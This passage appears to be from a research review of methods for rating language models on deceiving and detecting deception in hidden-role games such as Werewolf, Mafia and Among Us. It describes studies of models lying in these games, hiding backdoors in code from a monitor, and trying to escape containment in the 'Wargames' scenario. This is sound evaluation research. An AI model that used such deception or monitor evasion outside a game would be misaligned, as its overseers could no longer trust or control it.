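| Foaster | 7 | 42 of 42 | 5 | none in the ratings | 210 |
| Bailis and colleagues | 6 | 14 of 30 | 5 | 5 games per model | 100 |

Gemini Flash and GPT-4o never met in the 2024 tournament. Comparing them requires combining Flash's results against Gemini 1.5 Pro, the final between Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4, and GPT-4's results against GPT-4o. Every comparison between the two families depends on the same ten games in the final. If Gemini 1.5 Pro was lucky in those games, all three Gemini models look better than they are.

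Full round robins avoid this weakness, but doubling the number of models roughly quadruples the number of cells. Adding an eighth model to Foaster's tournament would require 14 new cells, or 70 games.

### Live matchmaking

A competition open to everyone can't fix its schedule in advance, because the organisers don't know who will enter. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes one such competition, held for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. Seventy-six teams submitted 944 agents for four games. An online server matched the agents and updated their ratings after every game. The ratings came from TrueSkill, which estimates each player's skill and how uncertain that estimate is, so it can handle players who have played different numbers of games.

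Teams could keep improving their agents during the first stage. For the final stage, the organisers froze the submissions, reset the ratings and required at least 50 games in Secret Mafia, a six-player version of Mafia, and at least 30 in each of the other three games. The final stage of Secret Mafia had 55 agents and 882 games, or about 96 seats per agent.

A minimum number of games limits a rating's uncertainty, but it does not give agents the same opponents. In the division for small open models, agents mostly met others with similar ratings, while agents in the unrestricted division met a broader pool that included the organisers' own baseline agents. The small-model winner finished on 27.2 points and the unrestricted winner on 13.9. The difference doesn't mean that the small models were better, and the organisers advise against comparing the divisions directly.

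Requiring a minimum number of games doesn't balance the roles either. One team reported that its agent won 88–96% of its games as mafia but only 16% as villager before the team improved it. If such an agent, by chance, plays mafia in three more of its 50 games than another agent does, it would win about two extra games on average. In a role-rotated schedule, every agent would play mafia equally often.

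Opponents' mistakes distorted the Secret Mafia ratings even more. Half of the final-stage games contained at least one error, usually an illegal move and sometimes an attempt to protect a player already out. A few models made a disproportionate share of these errors. An agent could therefore rise in the rankings by making legal moves while its opponents made errors, even if it could not deceive anyone.

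The organisers have since released a more controlled alternative. They froze a group of highly ranked small-model agents that rarely caused errors, and supply a fixed schedule in which a new agent plays them in balanced roles. The group is an *opponent panel*, the set of models a model is tested against. Because the panel does not change, agents tested months apart face the same opponents.

### Copies of one model or mixed teams

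All three round robins fill each team with copies of a single model, so every result involves only two models, which keeps the analysis simple. But a model playing the werewolves is always partnered with copies of itself, so its score also depends on how well those copies work together.

Foaster's transcripts suggest that two copies of the same model can give each other away as werewolves. In one game, two werewolves played by GPT-OSS-120B defended themselves with nearly the same argument about the witch. A villager remarked that they had read "the same script, word for word", and the village eliminated both. In another game, two Grok 4 werewolves defended each other so consistently that a village of Qwen3 models identified the pair. With a different model as partner, neither werewolf would have been exposed by this similarity. Foaster chose these games as illustrations and ran no mixed teams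 for comparison, so we can't tell how many points werewolves lose by behaving alike.

Copies of a model can also help each other, as DeepSeek's detective and villager may have done in Mini-Mafia. Someone who plans to use one model throughout a system might want to measure this effect.

Filling a team's seats with different models removes both the echo and the clue from writing style, but it also dilutes each model's influence. Suppose that replacing all four villagers with a better model raises the village's log-odds of winning by 0.8. If each seat matters equally and the effects add up, replacing one villager raises them by only 0.2. Measuring an effect a quarter as large with the same relative precision takes sixteen times as many games, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of games. But each mixed game provides evidence about four villagers at once, so the whole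 tournament needs about four times as many games.

The members of a mixed team also win or lose together, which makes it hard to measure each model's contribution. In Mini-Mafia, even a Grok villager usually lost to a Grok mafioso when the detective was Llama 3.1 8B, which often did not reveal its role. If a schedule paired Grok with Llama more often than it paired other villagers with Llama, Grok would look bad at detecting liars. An evaluator using mixed teams therefore has to rotate teammates as well as opponents. Ten models can form 210 villages of four, so a complete rotation is rarely practical.

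TrueSkill divides credit among teammates by treating a team's strength as the sum of its members' skills and adjusting every member's rating after a game. This works if each player's teammates vary enough between games and if skills do add up. They may not add up when, for example, a detective stays silent, which can waste most of a good villager's skill.

A compromise is to change the model in one seat and keep the others fixed, as Costa and Vicente do in many of their 140 configurations. The comparison then holds for those particular teammates. For a first estimate of deceptive and detective ability, teams made up of copies of one model are more efficient, as long as the evaluator describes the result as the team's ability.

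### Names, seats and speaking order

In Mini-Mafia, speaking order affects the outcome of a game, as do models and roles. Players speak in random order, and Costa and Vicente compared the results by who spoke last. The town won 64.6% of all 14,000 games, but 71.7% of those in which the detective spoke last, a difference of 7.1 percentage points. When the mafioso spoke last, the mafia's win rate was 6.0 points above its average.

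| Last speaker | Games won by the town |
|---|---|
| Detective | 71.7% |
| Villager | 63.6% |
| Mafioso | 58.6% |

The 7.1 points understate the effect a little, because the average includes the games in which the detective spoke last. Compared with only the games in which the detective did not, the gain is nearly 11 points. The top and bottom rows differ by 13 points, about as much as DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral 7B differ as mafiosi. Speaking last makes almost no difference for the villager, as one would expect if the effect comes from influencing the villager's vote.

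A player's name has less effect. Players called Bob won 56.0% of their games and players called Diana 53.8%, a difference of 2.2 points with a standard error of about 0.7. Alice and Charlie came in between. Costa and Vicente also report an advantage for male names, but it is only 0.4 points, well within the range of chance.

An effect like this is harmless if it is the same for every model. If the mafioso spoke last in every game, all ten mafiosi would benefit and their ranking would not change much, although the game would look easier for the hidden side. The effect distorts the ratings when the speaking order depends on the model. For example, software that seated players alphabetically by model name would always let Claude speak before Qwen, and the effect of that order would be mistaken for a difference in skill.

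Shuffling removes the link between model and seat on average, but small cells can still be uneven. If three players speak in random order and a cell has three games, the same role speaks last in all three games one time in nine. In a tournament with 90 such cells, this would happen in about ten. Playing every order equally often within each cell is better. If there are too few games for that, the evaluator can at least balance the orders over all of a model's games in a role.

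Bailis and colleagues drew the eight names for each game from a pool of 17. They also shuffled the list of names that players choose from when voting, because earlier work had found that models tend to pick the first or last option.

Another method is to use the same deal twice. When He and colleagues tested whether written strategy advice helps a model, they prepared 60 starting deals for each game and played them with and without the advice, so a lucky deal benefited both versions. A role swap could work the same way. Model A would play the werewolves and model B the village, and then they would switch sides, with the names, seats and special roles unchanged. In duplicate bridge, different partnerships likewise play identical hands.

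Schedules should not randomize advantages that players win through their own decisions. In the tournament by Bailis and colleagues, players bid from 0 to 4 for the next turn to speak, and the highest bidder got it. GPT-4 werewolves spoke 3.1 times per round on average, compared with 1.8 times for Gemini 1.5 Pro werewolves. In Foaster's game, players choose between defending themselves, attacking someone and analysing the situation, and those who choose analysis speak last. The players also elect a mayor, who breaks ties in votes. GPT-5 almost always ran for mayor as a werewolf and usually won. Assigning the office at random would have hidden part of the skill Foaster wanted to measure.

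### Differences that remain after rotation

Rotation cancels the opponents' average strength and any advantage the rules give the hidden side. Shuffling names and seats averages out their effects too, though some luck remains when there are few games. Rotation does not remove the effect of anything that stays the same for a model in every cell.

He and colleagues, for example, ran their Qwen3 models with step-by-step thinking switched off but left GPT-5-mini at its default level of reasoning. GPT-5-mini came first overall, but its setting was the same against every opponent and in every role, so further rotation would not show how much of its lead comes from the extra reasoning. Measuring that would require entering the same model twice with different settings.

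A weakness in the instructions affects every matchup in the schedule equally. In Chameleon, a game in that tournament, all players except one know a secret word, and the odd one out, the Chameleon, has to blend in. The prompt doesn't warn the others that the Chameleon can read their discussion. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never gave the word away as a clue, but they named it in the discussion in 70% and 96% of their games. A caught Chameleon guessed the word 63% of the time when players had named it and 15% of the time otherwise. The schedule was fair because every model received the same prompt, but the results can't show whether the models would have kept the secret if they had been warned. Costa and Vicente likewise note that their scores could shift under a different prompt, since they used a single template for the main experiment.

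Rotation also does not show whether the panel was well chosen. Foaster chose models that already played Werewolf reasonably well, and it notes that the model in last place is not necessarily bad at the game. That model might finish in the middle of a weaker field. And if a deceiver does unusually well against one particular detector, averaging over the panel hides that result.

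## When the game itself favours one side

In a hidden-role game, the schedule is balanced if every model plays each role as often as every other model does. The rules are balanced if each side wins about half the games when the players are equally skilled. The edge that unbalanced rules give one side is the *role advantage*.

Alternating colours is enough for chess, but for Werewolf Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues changed the rules as well.

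### Unequal role counts

Suppose models A and B are equally good at deceiving and detecting, and the hidden side wins 35% of the games between them. (Mafiosi won about the same share of all the games Costa and Vicente ran.) A plays the hidden role in 700 of their 1,000 games because of careless scheduling.

| A's role | Games | Win rate | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 700 | 35% | 245 |
| Detecting | 300 | 65% | 195 |
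| Both | 1,000 | 44% | 440 |

A wins 440 of the 1,000 games and B wins 560, so a rating based on total wins puts A about 42 Elo points below B, even though the two models are equally good. Playing more games doesn't help, because 10,000 games in the same proportions would also give A 44% of the wins.

The size of the error follows from two numbers. If a model has the hidden role in a share s of its games, and the hidden side wins a share h of games between equals, the model's expected win rate is

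1/2 + 2(s − 1/2)(h − 1/2)

The second term is the error, and it is zero if either s or h is one half. The evaluator can set s exactly, but h depends on the game and on who plays it. With 500 games in each role, A wins 175 as the hidden side and 325 as the detecting side, for a total of 500. If the hidden side won only 5% of games, A would win 25 and 475, which is still 500 in total.

In larger games, models need to play the hidden role equally often, but not in half their games. With two werewolves among eight players, each model can be a werewolf in a quarter of its games, and the rules then shift every model's expected win rate by the same amount. Random dealing comes close to this if there are enough games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran 31,472 games with eight models, so under random dealing the share of games in which a model was a werewolf would typically be off by only about 0.25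 percentage points. In *MINDGAMES*, some roles in the word game Codenames came up too often in the first stage among models with as few as eight games. The imbalance mostly disappeared in the final stage, where the minimum was 30. Evaluators should count roles from the deal rather than the players' logs, since the released data omit anyone killed before their first move, which makes villagers look rarer than they were.

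### Room to tell models apart

A lopsided game is still fair if both models play each role equally often, but it can hide a real difference in skill. Suppose models A and B play each other this way, and A is better: replacing B with A raises either side's log-odds of winning by 0.41, which would turn a 50% chance into 60%.

| Hidden side's win rate between equals | A's win rate when hidden | A's win rate when detecting | A's overall win rate | Apparent Elo lead |
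|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 70 |
| 35% | 44.7% | 73.6% | 59.1% | 64 |
| 20% | 27.3% | 85.7% | 56.5% | 45 |
| 5% | 7.3% | 96.6% | 52.0% | 14 |

A's true lead is 70 points in every row. When the hidden side wins 35% of games, the overall win rate still reflects nearly all of that lead, so moderate imbalance does little harm. When the hidden side wins only 5%, both models almost always lose when hidden and almost always win when detecting, so the overall win rate reflects little of A's lead. Rating the two roles separately would recover the 70 points, but the evaluator would need about five times as many games as in the even game to be equally sure that A is better.

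Some real games come close to these extremes. When each of the ten models that He and colleagues tested played against itself, the Chameleon won at least 90% of games. In Undercover, the hidden players receive a different secret word from the majority and have to work out that they are in the minority. When GPT-4o played this game against itself, the hidden players lost all 30 games.

An even game isn't necessarily a good test either, since a coin toss is even but involves no skill. When He and colleagues replayed their Werewolf games without the discussion phase, the werewolves' win rate rose from 56% to 73%, and the gap between the best and worst ratings shrank from 725 to 232 Elo points. Judging by the table, a game that one side wins 73% of the time still leaves plenty of room for ratings to differ, so most of the shrinkage probably comes from removing the conversation, where the models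 differ most.

### Changing the rules of Werewolf

In pilot games, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that the standard eight-player rules strongly favoured the village. The seer could announce their role on the first day, and the doctor could then protect them every night. The werewolves could not kill the seer, who investigated another player each night. A village that knows this plan can win without being especially good at judging who is lying.

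Nobody can compute perfect play for a game of free conversation, so the team estimated the balance through self-play. Gemini 3 Pro Preview played all eight seats in 500 games under each of four rule sets.

| Rule set | Who speaks and votes first | Tied vote | Doctor may protect themselves | Doctor may protect the same player twice running | Village wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Random | Random player eliminated | Yes | Yes | 73.4% |
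| No self-protection | Random | Random player eliminated | No | Yes | 72.4% |
| Fixed order | Fixed | Nobody eliminated | No | Yes | 60.6% |
| Final | Rotates each round | Nobody eliminated | No | No | 56.7% |

The final rules reduced the village's advantage from 176 Elo points to 47 but did not remove it. The 95% confidence interval for the village's win rate runs from 52.4% to 61.0%, which is entirely above 50%.

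The ban on protecting the same player twice running was meant to counter the seer and doctor's plan, but the experiment doesn't show that it had much effect. It was introduced in the last rule set, together with the rotating order, and the win rate fell by only 3.9 points, which could easily be due to chance in samples of 500. The large drop came one step earlier, when the team fixed the order of play and stopped eliminating anyone after a tie. Perhaps a divided village now loses its chance to eliminate a werewolf, while the werewolves still kill at night. Because both rules changed together, separating their effects would require changing one at a time.

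The software around a game can also shift its balance. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, built a version of Among Us inside Minecraft. Two impostors try to kill six crewmates before the crewmates finish their tasks or vote the impostors out. In a pilot, the impostors could see only what was near them instead of the full map. They killed nobody in ten games, five with each of two models. Their win rate fell from 40% to 0% with GPT-4.1-mini and from 40% to 20% with Qwen3.6-27B, whose only win came from a rule that awards the game to the impostors after 200 steps.

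Ten games without a kill are good evidence that the impostors could no longer play properly. Five games are far too few to measure a win rate, though, because one win in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 62%, which includes the original 40%.

### A model's rating in each role

He and colleagues rated each model separately on the two sides of six hidden-role games. The role gap is a model's rating on the hidden side minus its rating on the detecting side. It exceeded 100 Elo points in either direction in 37 of the 60 combinations of model and game, with a median size of 190.

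Under the additive model, a language model's role gap is μ + a_i − b_i in Elo points, so it mixes the advantage in the rules (μ) with the model's relative skill in the two roles (a_i − b_i). The same sum predicts the result when the model plays itself. In Resistance, players choose teams for missions that hidden Spies try to sabotage. GPT-5-mini's role gap there was −220, which predicts that its Spies win 22% of self-play games, and they won 33%. Qwen2.5-3B's role gap of +447 predicts 93%, and its Spies won all 60 games.

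To estimate how much the game itself favours one side, He and colleagues also ran games in which every player picks legal moves at random. They treated any advantage one side had in these games as the game's own and subtracted it from each model's gap.

Resistance is nearly even under random play, so its large gaps must come from the models, though not necessarily from deception. Qwen2.5-3B was average as a Spy, with a rating of 1050, but the worst model on the Resistance side, at 603. It approved 22% of proposed teams that contained a Spy and only 7% of those that didn't. GPT-5-mini was also average as a Spy, at 1076, but it was the best Resistance player, at 1296. It put a Spy on 43% of the teams it proposed, compared with 79% for random selection.

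Under random play, Chameleon gives its hidden side a 200-point edge, or about a 76% chance of winning. All ten models had higher ratings as the Chameleon than as the other players, but Qwen3-1.7B's lead was only 52 points, 148 less than the lead under random play. In Spyfall, every model had a lower rating as the spy than as the other players. Random players had an even larger deficit as the spy, so subtracting the random-play gap made all ten models' gaps positive. An evaluator who looked only at the raw gaps would conclude that language models are good Chameleons and bad spies, even though much of the difference comes from the rules.

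### Deviations from a model's average

*MINDGAMES* measures role advantage without any extra games. It takes a model's win rate in a role and subtracts that model's average win rate over all its roles:

A_mr = w_mr − w̄_m

Here w_mr is the win rate of model m in role r, and w̄_m is the unweighted average of its win rates across roles. Subtracting the average removes the model's overall strength, so strong and weak models can be compared. In Codenames, where two teams of equal size have matching roles, the deviations clustered around zero. In Secret Mafia, most models did better than their own average as mafia and worse as villager, doctor or detective.

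The size of these deviations depends on how many roles each side has. Suppose a model wins 60% of its games as mafia and 40% in each of the three village roles. Its average across roles is 45%, so the mafia role deviates by +15 points and each village role by −5. If the village had only one role, the average would be 50% and the mafia deviation would be +10, even though the model's win rate on each side hadn't changed. Averaging the roles within each side first would avoid this. The measure also uses percentage points, which understate differences near 0% and 100%.

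The competition's organisers conclude that the mafia role has an inherent strategic advantage. This is plausible given the player numbers. Two mafiosi start against four others, the first kill leaves two against three, and one wrong vote leaves two against two, which is a mafia win. In eight-player Werewolf, the village can still win after one wrong vote. But errors ended many Secret Mafia games early, after fewer than three turns on average instead of the usual eight to twelve. The mafia's advantage may therefore come partly from villagers' illegal moves, and a count of only error-free games would be more convincing.

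### Different baselines for the same game

These methods all compare a game's results with a baseline meant to represent equal skill. One can object that no such baseline is neutral. In chess, both players do the same job, so it makes sense to call them equally good. Deceiving and detecting are different jobs, and tournament results don't show how much skill at one equals a given amount of skill at the other. If towns usually win, the rules may favour them, or the models may be better at detecting lies than at telling them.

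Mini-Mafia shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. If all three surviving players vote at random for one of the other two, each is equally likely to be arrested, so the town wins one time in three. A more sensible baseline without discussion has the detective vote for the mafioso while the other two guess. Half the time the villager also votes for the mafioso, and the town wins. If the villager votes for the detective instead, the mafioso either does the same and wins, or votes for the villager and creates a three-way tie, which the town wins one time in three. The town's chance of winning is then 1/2 + 1/12, or 58%.

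| Baseline for Mini-Mafia | Mafioso's win rate | Mafioso's edge in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes at random | 67% | +120 |
| Nobody speaks, but the detective uses the investigation | 42% | −58 |
| Average mafioso against average town, five models | 26% | −177 |
| Self-play, Grok 3 Mini | 8% | −424 |
| Self-play, Mistral 7B | 54% | +28 |

All five rows describe the same rules, yet two of them favour the mafioso and three favour the town.

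Random play has the advantage of not depending on any language model, but random players can't persuade anyone or pass on what they have learned, and conversation is a large part of these games. In the Werewolf games that He and colleagues replayed without discussion, villagers other than the seer named a werewolf in 40% of their votes, about the same as random guessing. With discussion, they did so in 53%. Random play therefore measures the game's balance without discussion, the village's main tool. The baseline could also change with the procedure for drawing random moves. He and colleagues' random player picks a type of action first and then a particular version of it.

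Self-play includes the conversation, but its result depends on the model. Under He and colleagues' six-player Werewolf rules, the werewolves won 37% of self-play games with GPT-5-mini and 90% with Gemma3-12B. That 53-point difference is more than three times the shift that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues produced by changing the rules. They acknowledge that self-play win rates vary with the model and treat theirs mainly as a way to compare rule sets. Even this comparison may not carry over to other models, since banning the seer and doctor's plan has no effect on a model that never uses the plan.

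The objection holds for claims that compare a model's two roles. Whether a model is better at deceiving than at detecting depends on the baseline, as the Spyfall gaps show, so an evaluator who makes such a claim should name the baseline. The objection doesn't apply to comparisons between models in the same role against the same opponents, because μ cancels. It also doesn't apply to the difference between two models' role gaps in one game. In Resistance, for example, the gaps of GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-3B differ by 667 points, and subtracting the same baseline from both doesn't change that difference.

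Designers who adjust the rules have to choose a baseline, but they can use more than one. Self-play with several models of different strengths would show whether a rule change helps the same side each time. If the werewolves win 40% of games with one model and 75% with another, further rule changes won't make the game even for both.

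## Separate ratings for deceiving and detecting

Adding each model's wins across roles into a single rating hides most of what role rotation reveals. For example, three invented models play a game whose rules favour neither side. X deceives well and detects badly, Y does the opposite, and Z is average at both. The table gives the share of games that the detecting model wins.

| Detecting model | X hidden | Y hidden | Z hidden |
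|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| Y | 50% | 90% | 75% |
| Z | 25% | 75% | 50% |

Suppose the models play every cross-play cell equally often. In the hidden role, X wins 50% of its games against Y and 75% against Z, an average of 62.5%. As the detecting side, it wins 50% against Y and 25% against Z, an average of 37.5%. It therefore wins half its games overall. Y averages 37.5% in the hidden role and 62.5% as the detecting side, and Z wins half its games in each role. A pooled rating gives all three models the same score, although Y is the best of them at catching liars and X is the worst. Correcting the rating for role advantage doesn't help, because neither role has an advantage in this game.

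A pooled rating can also make other findings hard to interpret. He et al. rated ten models in hidden-role games, pooling both sides, and found that the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.81 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This could mean that knowledgeable models are better at lying, at catching liars, or at both.

### One score for each role

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, wanted to know how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. They call the supervising player the Guard and the player trying to get past it the Houdini. Every model plays the Guard against every model as the Houdini, itself included, and the Guard's win rates fill a square grid like the one above. Each model then gets two scores, E_G for its play as the Guard and E_H for its play as the Houdini. The Guard's predicted chance of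 winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

This is the ordinary Elo formula, except that each model counts as two players, one for each role. It is also the additive model in Elo units, with the role advantage included in the scores.

The invented results are simple enough to convert to ratings by hand. On the Elo scale, a detector that wins 75% of its games is rated 191 points above the deceiver, and one that wins 90% is rated 382 points above. Win rates of 25% and 10% put the detector 191 and 382 points below.

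| Detecting model | X hidden | Y hidden | Z hidden | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −382 | 0 | −191 | −191 |
| Y | 0 | 382 | 191 | 191 |
| Z | −191 | 191 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | −191 | 191 | 0 | 0 |

The row averages compare how the detectors do against the same three deceivers. Y is 191 points better than Z as a detector, and X is 191 points worse. The column averages compare the deceivers, but with the sign reversed, because a high average means the detectors often win. So X is 191 points better than Z as a deceiver, and Y is 191 points worse.

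To turn these differences into ratings, we have to fix one score. If we set Z's detecting score to 1500, its hidden score must also be 1500, because each role wins half of Z's self-play games. The differences then determine the other scores.

| Model | Detecting score (E_G) | Hidden score (E_H) |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1309 | 1691 |
| Y | 1691 | 1309 |
| Z | 1500 | 1500 |

As a check, Y's detecting score is 191 points above Z's hidden score, which predicts the 75% in the first table. Any other starting point would give the same predictions.

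The invented results fit the formula exactly, but real results never do. Engels and colleagues therefore search for the scores that make this sum over all cells as large as possible:

observed win rate × ln(p) + (1 − observed win rate) × ln(1 − p)

If a Guard won 75% of the games in a cell, predicting 75% contributes −0.56 to the sum, predicting 50% contributes −0.69 and predicting 95% contributes −0.79, so the fit penalises overconfident predictions. With the best scores, each model's average predicted win rate in each role equals its observed average. Engels and colleagues estimate the uncertainty in the scores by resampling the results 200 times and repeating the fit each time.

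Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Chess federations update Elo ratings after games, so the order of the results matters. A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the results together, which suits a tournament in which the models don't change.

### Models that never lose

The hand calculation fails if a cell contains 0% or 100%, because the Elo difference for that cell is infinite. If Y had caught its own copies in all ten games instead of nine, its row and column averages would both be infinite. A joint fit still works, because Y sometimes loses to X and Z as a detector and sometimes beats them in the hidden role. Those results keep both of Y's scores finite, and the fit predicts a rate below 100% for the self-play cell.

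The fit fails if Y wins every game as a detector. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) gives the simplest example, a player who wins five games out of five. If the player's chance of winning is p, the probability of that record is p⁵, which is largest when p is 1. No finite rating makes p equal to 1, so raising the rating always improves the fit.

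Lester Ford published a condition in 1957 for ratings to be finite: there must be no way to divide the players into two groups so that one has never lost to the other. A single undefeated model violates this condition. In a role-rotated tournament, the two groups could also be all the detectors and all the deceivers. If the rules favoured the detectors so heavily that the deceivers never won, no finite set of scores would fit best. Adding a separate term for role advantage wouldn't solve this, since *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (Yan, 2014) finds the same problem in models with a term for home-field advantage.

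The usual remedy is regularisation, which pulls the scores slightly towards each other. An evaluator can add a few imaginary wins and losses, or use a ridge penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the squared scores from the quantity that the fit maximises. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) shows how to choose the size of the penalty from the data. For their tournament, He and colleagues use a regularised Bradley–Terry fit.

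Regularisation always produces a number, but for an undefeated model that number depends heavily on how the evaluator applied it. Consider a detector that has beaten one deceiver in all their games:

| Record | Imaginary games added | Adjusted win rate | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 wins in 10 | Half a win, half a loss | 95.5% | 529 |
| 10 wins in 10 | One win, one loss | 91.7% | 417 |
| 100 wins in 100 | One win, one loss | 99.0% | 802 |

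The first two rows describe the same ten games and differ by 112 points. The games are evidence that the detector is well ahead of this deceiver, but they don't establish by how much, so a leaderboard with undefeated models should state what correction it used.

### Subtracting one score from the other

In the worked example, X's hidden score is 382 points above its detecting score, while Z's two scores are equal. These comparisons don't by themselves show that X is better at deceiving than at detecting, or that Z is equally good at both.

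Suppose the designers give the detecting side a hint that triples its odds of winning in every cell. A new fit could keep the deceiving scores the same and raise every detecting score by 191 points. Z would then have 1691 for detecting and 1500 for deceiving, although Z itself hasn't changed. A hint that multiplied the odds by 27 would raise the detecting scores by 573 points, and even X, the worst detector of the three, would then score higher for detecting than for deceiving.

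A model's role gap is the difference between its deceiving and detecting scores. This gap depends on the game's rules as well as the model's skills, so before saying that a model deceives better than it detects, an evaluator has to choose which gap counts as equal skill. This could be the gap under random play or the average gap in the panel.

Subtracting one rating from the other is even less informative when the evaluator calculates the two sets of ratings separately and gives each its own starting point. In *Among Us*, every model starts at 1500 in both roles. Two charts of the deception ratings, based on the same games, have different scales, one from 1500 to 1900 and the other from 1350 to 1650. A model's deception rating minus its detection rating would therefore depend on which chart was used.

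Trends and differences between two models' role gaps don't depend on where the zero is set. If detecting scores rise faster with general ability than deceiving scores do, the detecting side wins more often in games between equally capable models as the models improve.

### How the scores change with general ability

Engels and colleagues used their scores to study such trends. They tested 14 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, and measured general ability by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They plotted the role scores against these ratings and fitted a line that could flatten at the bottom, for models too weak to play the game, and at the top, where further ability brings no benefit.

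Their Mafia has one mafioso and five villagers. There is no detective, so the villagers have only the discussion, the votes and the night kills to go on. The models' scores rose with general ability in both roles, and the detecting scores rose faster. Since each model met every opponent in each role, differences in opponents can't explain this. But one model plays all five villagers, so a better model in that role improves five players, while a better model as the mafioso improves only one. The result therefore shows that a village gains more from a better model than a mafioso does, but not that a single villager does.

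The other three games gave different results.

| Game | Score on the hidden side | Score on the detecting side |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises | Rises faster |
| Debate | Flat | Rises |
| Backdoor Code | Rises faster | Rises slowly |
| Wargames | Flat | Rises |

In Debate, two debaters (the Houdini) argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge (the Guard) chooses between them. Better models scored higher as judges on three of the four sets of questions, but judges' scores were mostly flat on the fourth, BoolQ. The debaters' scores were flat on all four, which Engels and colleagues expected because the debaters work against each other. The same model plays both debaters in each cell, so a more persuasive model strengthens the case for the right answer as well as the wrong one. Better models could therefore still be better at persuading a judge of something false.

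A rising score can be misleading too. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a program. It wins if the program passes the original tests, fails on an input the Houdini chose and doesn't arouse the Guard's suspicion. More capable models won more often as the Houdini because they more often wrote a flaw that worked, but their working flaws were no harder to spot. Their scores rose because they programmed better, with no sign that they were better at deception.

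In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to contain it. Gemini 2.0 Flash narrates the events and decides whether the escape succeeded. Models with greater general ability scored higher as the monitor but not as the escaping system. Both scores, however, depend on this one narrator's judgment of what is convincing.

The detecting side can have the steeper line and still be behind. Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how well a trusted model could supervise one with a general rating 400 points higher. They allowed the trusted model to vet a slightly stronger model, which would vet the next one, and so on. Even with the best number of steps, the estimated success rate was only 13.5% in Mafia, and 10.0% in Backdoor Code, where the slopes favour the hidden side.

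A model's general ability also does not reliably predict its score in each role. In Mini-Mafia, Costa and Vicente found that larger models were not uniformly better, and Grok 3 Mini, a small and cheap model, was significantly better at detecting deception than Claude Opus 4.1.

### Does deception outrun detection?

Two projects from 2025 reached more worrying conclusions. In *The Traitors*, Curvo (2025) ran a game in which three traitors hide among seven faithful players. With GPT-4o, 93% of the traitors survived to the end, and only 10% of the faithful players' votes were for a traitor. With DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, 33% of the traitors survived and about 55% of the votes were correct. Curvo suggests that deception may improve faster than detection as models advance. Agarwal and colleagues later cited the game as one in which models lied but were easily deceived.

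In each game, one model filled all ten seats, so no model played against another. Curvo also ran only ten games per model. As with any self-play result, GPT-4o's traitors may have survived only because its faithful players voted badly. The separate score for successful deception doesn't help settle this, since it was a perfect 1.00 for all three models.

So the conclusion doesn't follow. An experiment could start to separate the two skills by putting GPT-4o's traitors among faithful players run by DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek-V3's traitors among faithful players run by GPT-4o. Curvo describes the findings as preliminary and the framework as the main contribution.

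The evidence from *Among Us* is stronger. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games, each with two impostors and five crewmates drawn at random from 18 models. Over many games, random draws give every model a similar mix of opponents and teammates, even without a rotated schedule. If the draws were even, each model filled about 228 impostor seats and 571 crewmate seats.

After each game, the software updated an impostor's deception rating with the rule

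new rating = old rating + 32 × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the Elo formula gives the expected result, using the crewmates' average rating as the opponent's rating. An impostor who beats crewmates whose average rating equals its own gains 16 points. Crewmates have a detection rating that is calculated in a similar way. The order of the games affects ratings like these, so it helps that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso averaged over 1,000 random resamples.

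They found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had much higher deception ratings than the other models but similar detection ratings. To compare the two roles, they drew a line with a slope of 1 through the average of both ratings, and most reasoning models were above it. Because the line is defined by the average of these 18 models, the results support the claim that reasoning models lean more towards deception than the rest of the panel, but not that they deceive better than they detect in any absolute sense.

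Even the relative claim is uncertain. Crewmates can win by completing their tasks without identifying an impostor, so the detection rating measures more than detection. The line also gives a point of either rating equal weight, although impostors play in a team of two and crewmates in a team of five. A model equally strong in both roles will usually affect the result more as an impostor, which puts it above the line.

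The number of seats might also explain why Engels and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Mafia. Suppose a better model adds 100 Elo points to the hidden side when it takes one hidden seat, and 30 to the detecting side for each detecting seat it takes. If it plays all five villagers, it adds 150 points in detection, more than the 100 in deception. If it plays one crewmate in a mixed team, it adds only 30. The same improvement would look like a gain mainly in detection when the model plays every villager, and mainly in deception when it plays a single crewmate.

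Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also ran 400 games with only Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Phi-4, covering both role assignments and self-play for each model, which is enough to compare the two in each role. Llama was the better impostor and Phi-4 the better crewmate. This fits the idea that larger models are relatively better at deceiving, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Better detectors that are not better deceivers

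Carrot-Parsnip is a much simpler game. One of five players is secretly the Parsnip, and the other four are Carrots. After three rounds of discussion everybody votes, and a player with at least three votes is out. The Carrots win if they vote out the Parsnip, and otherwise the Parsnip wins. If the Carrots agreed on a random player each time, they would win 20% of games.

Five models played this game. Each played every model, including itself, ten times in each role, for a total of 250 games.

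| Model | Wins as the Carrots, of 50 | Wins as the Parsnip, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 39 | 32 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16 | 38 |
| Ministral 8B | 13 | 32 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 13 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 11 | 25 |

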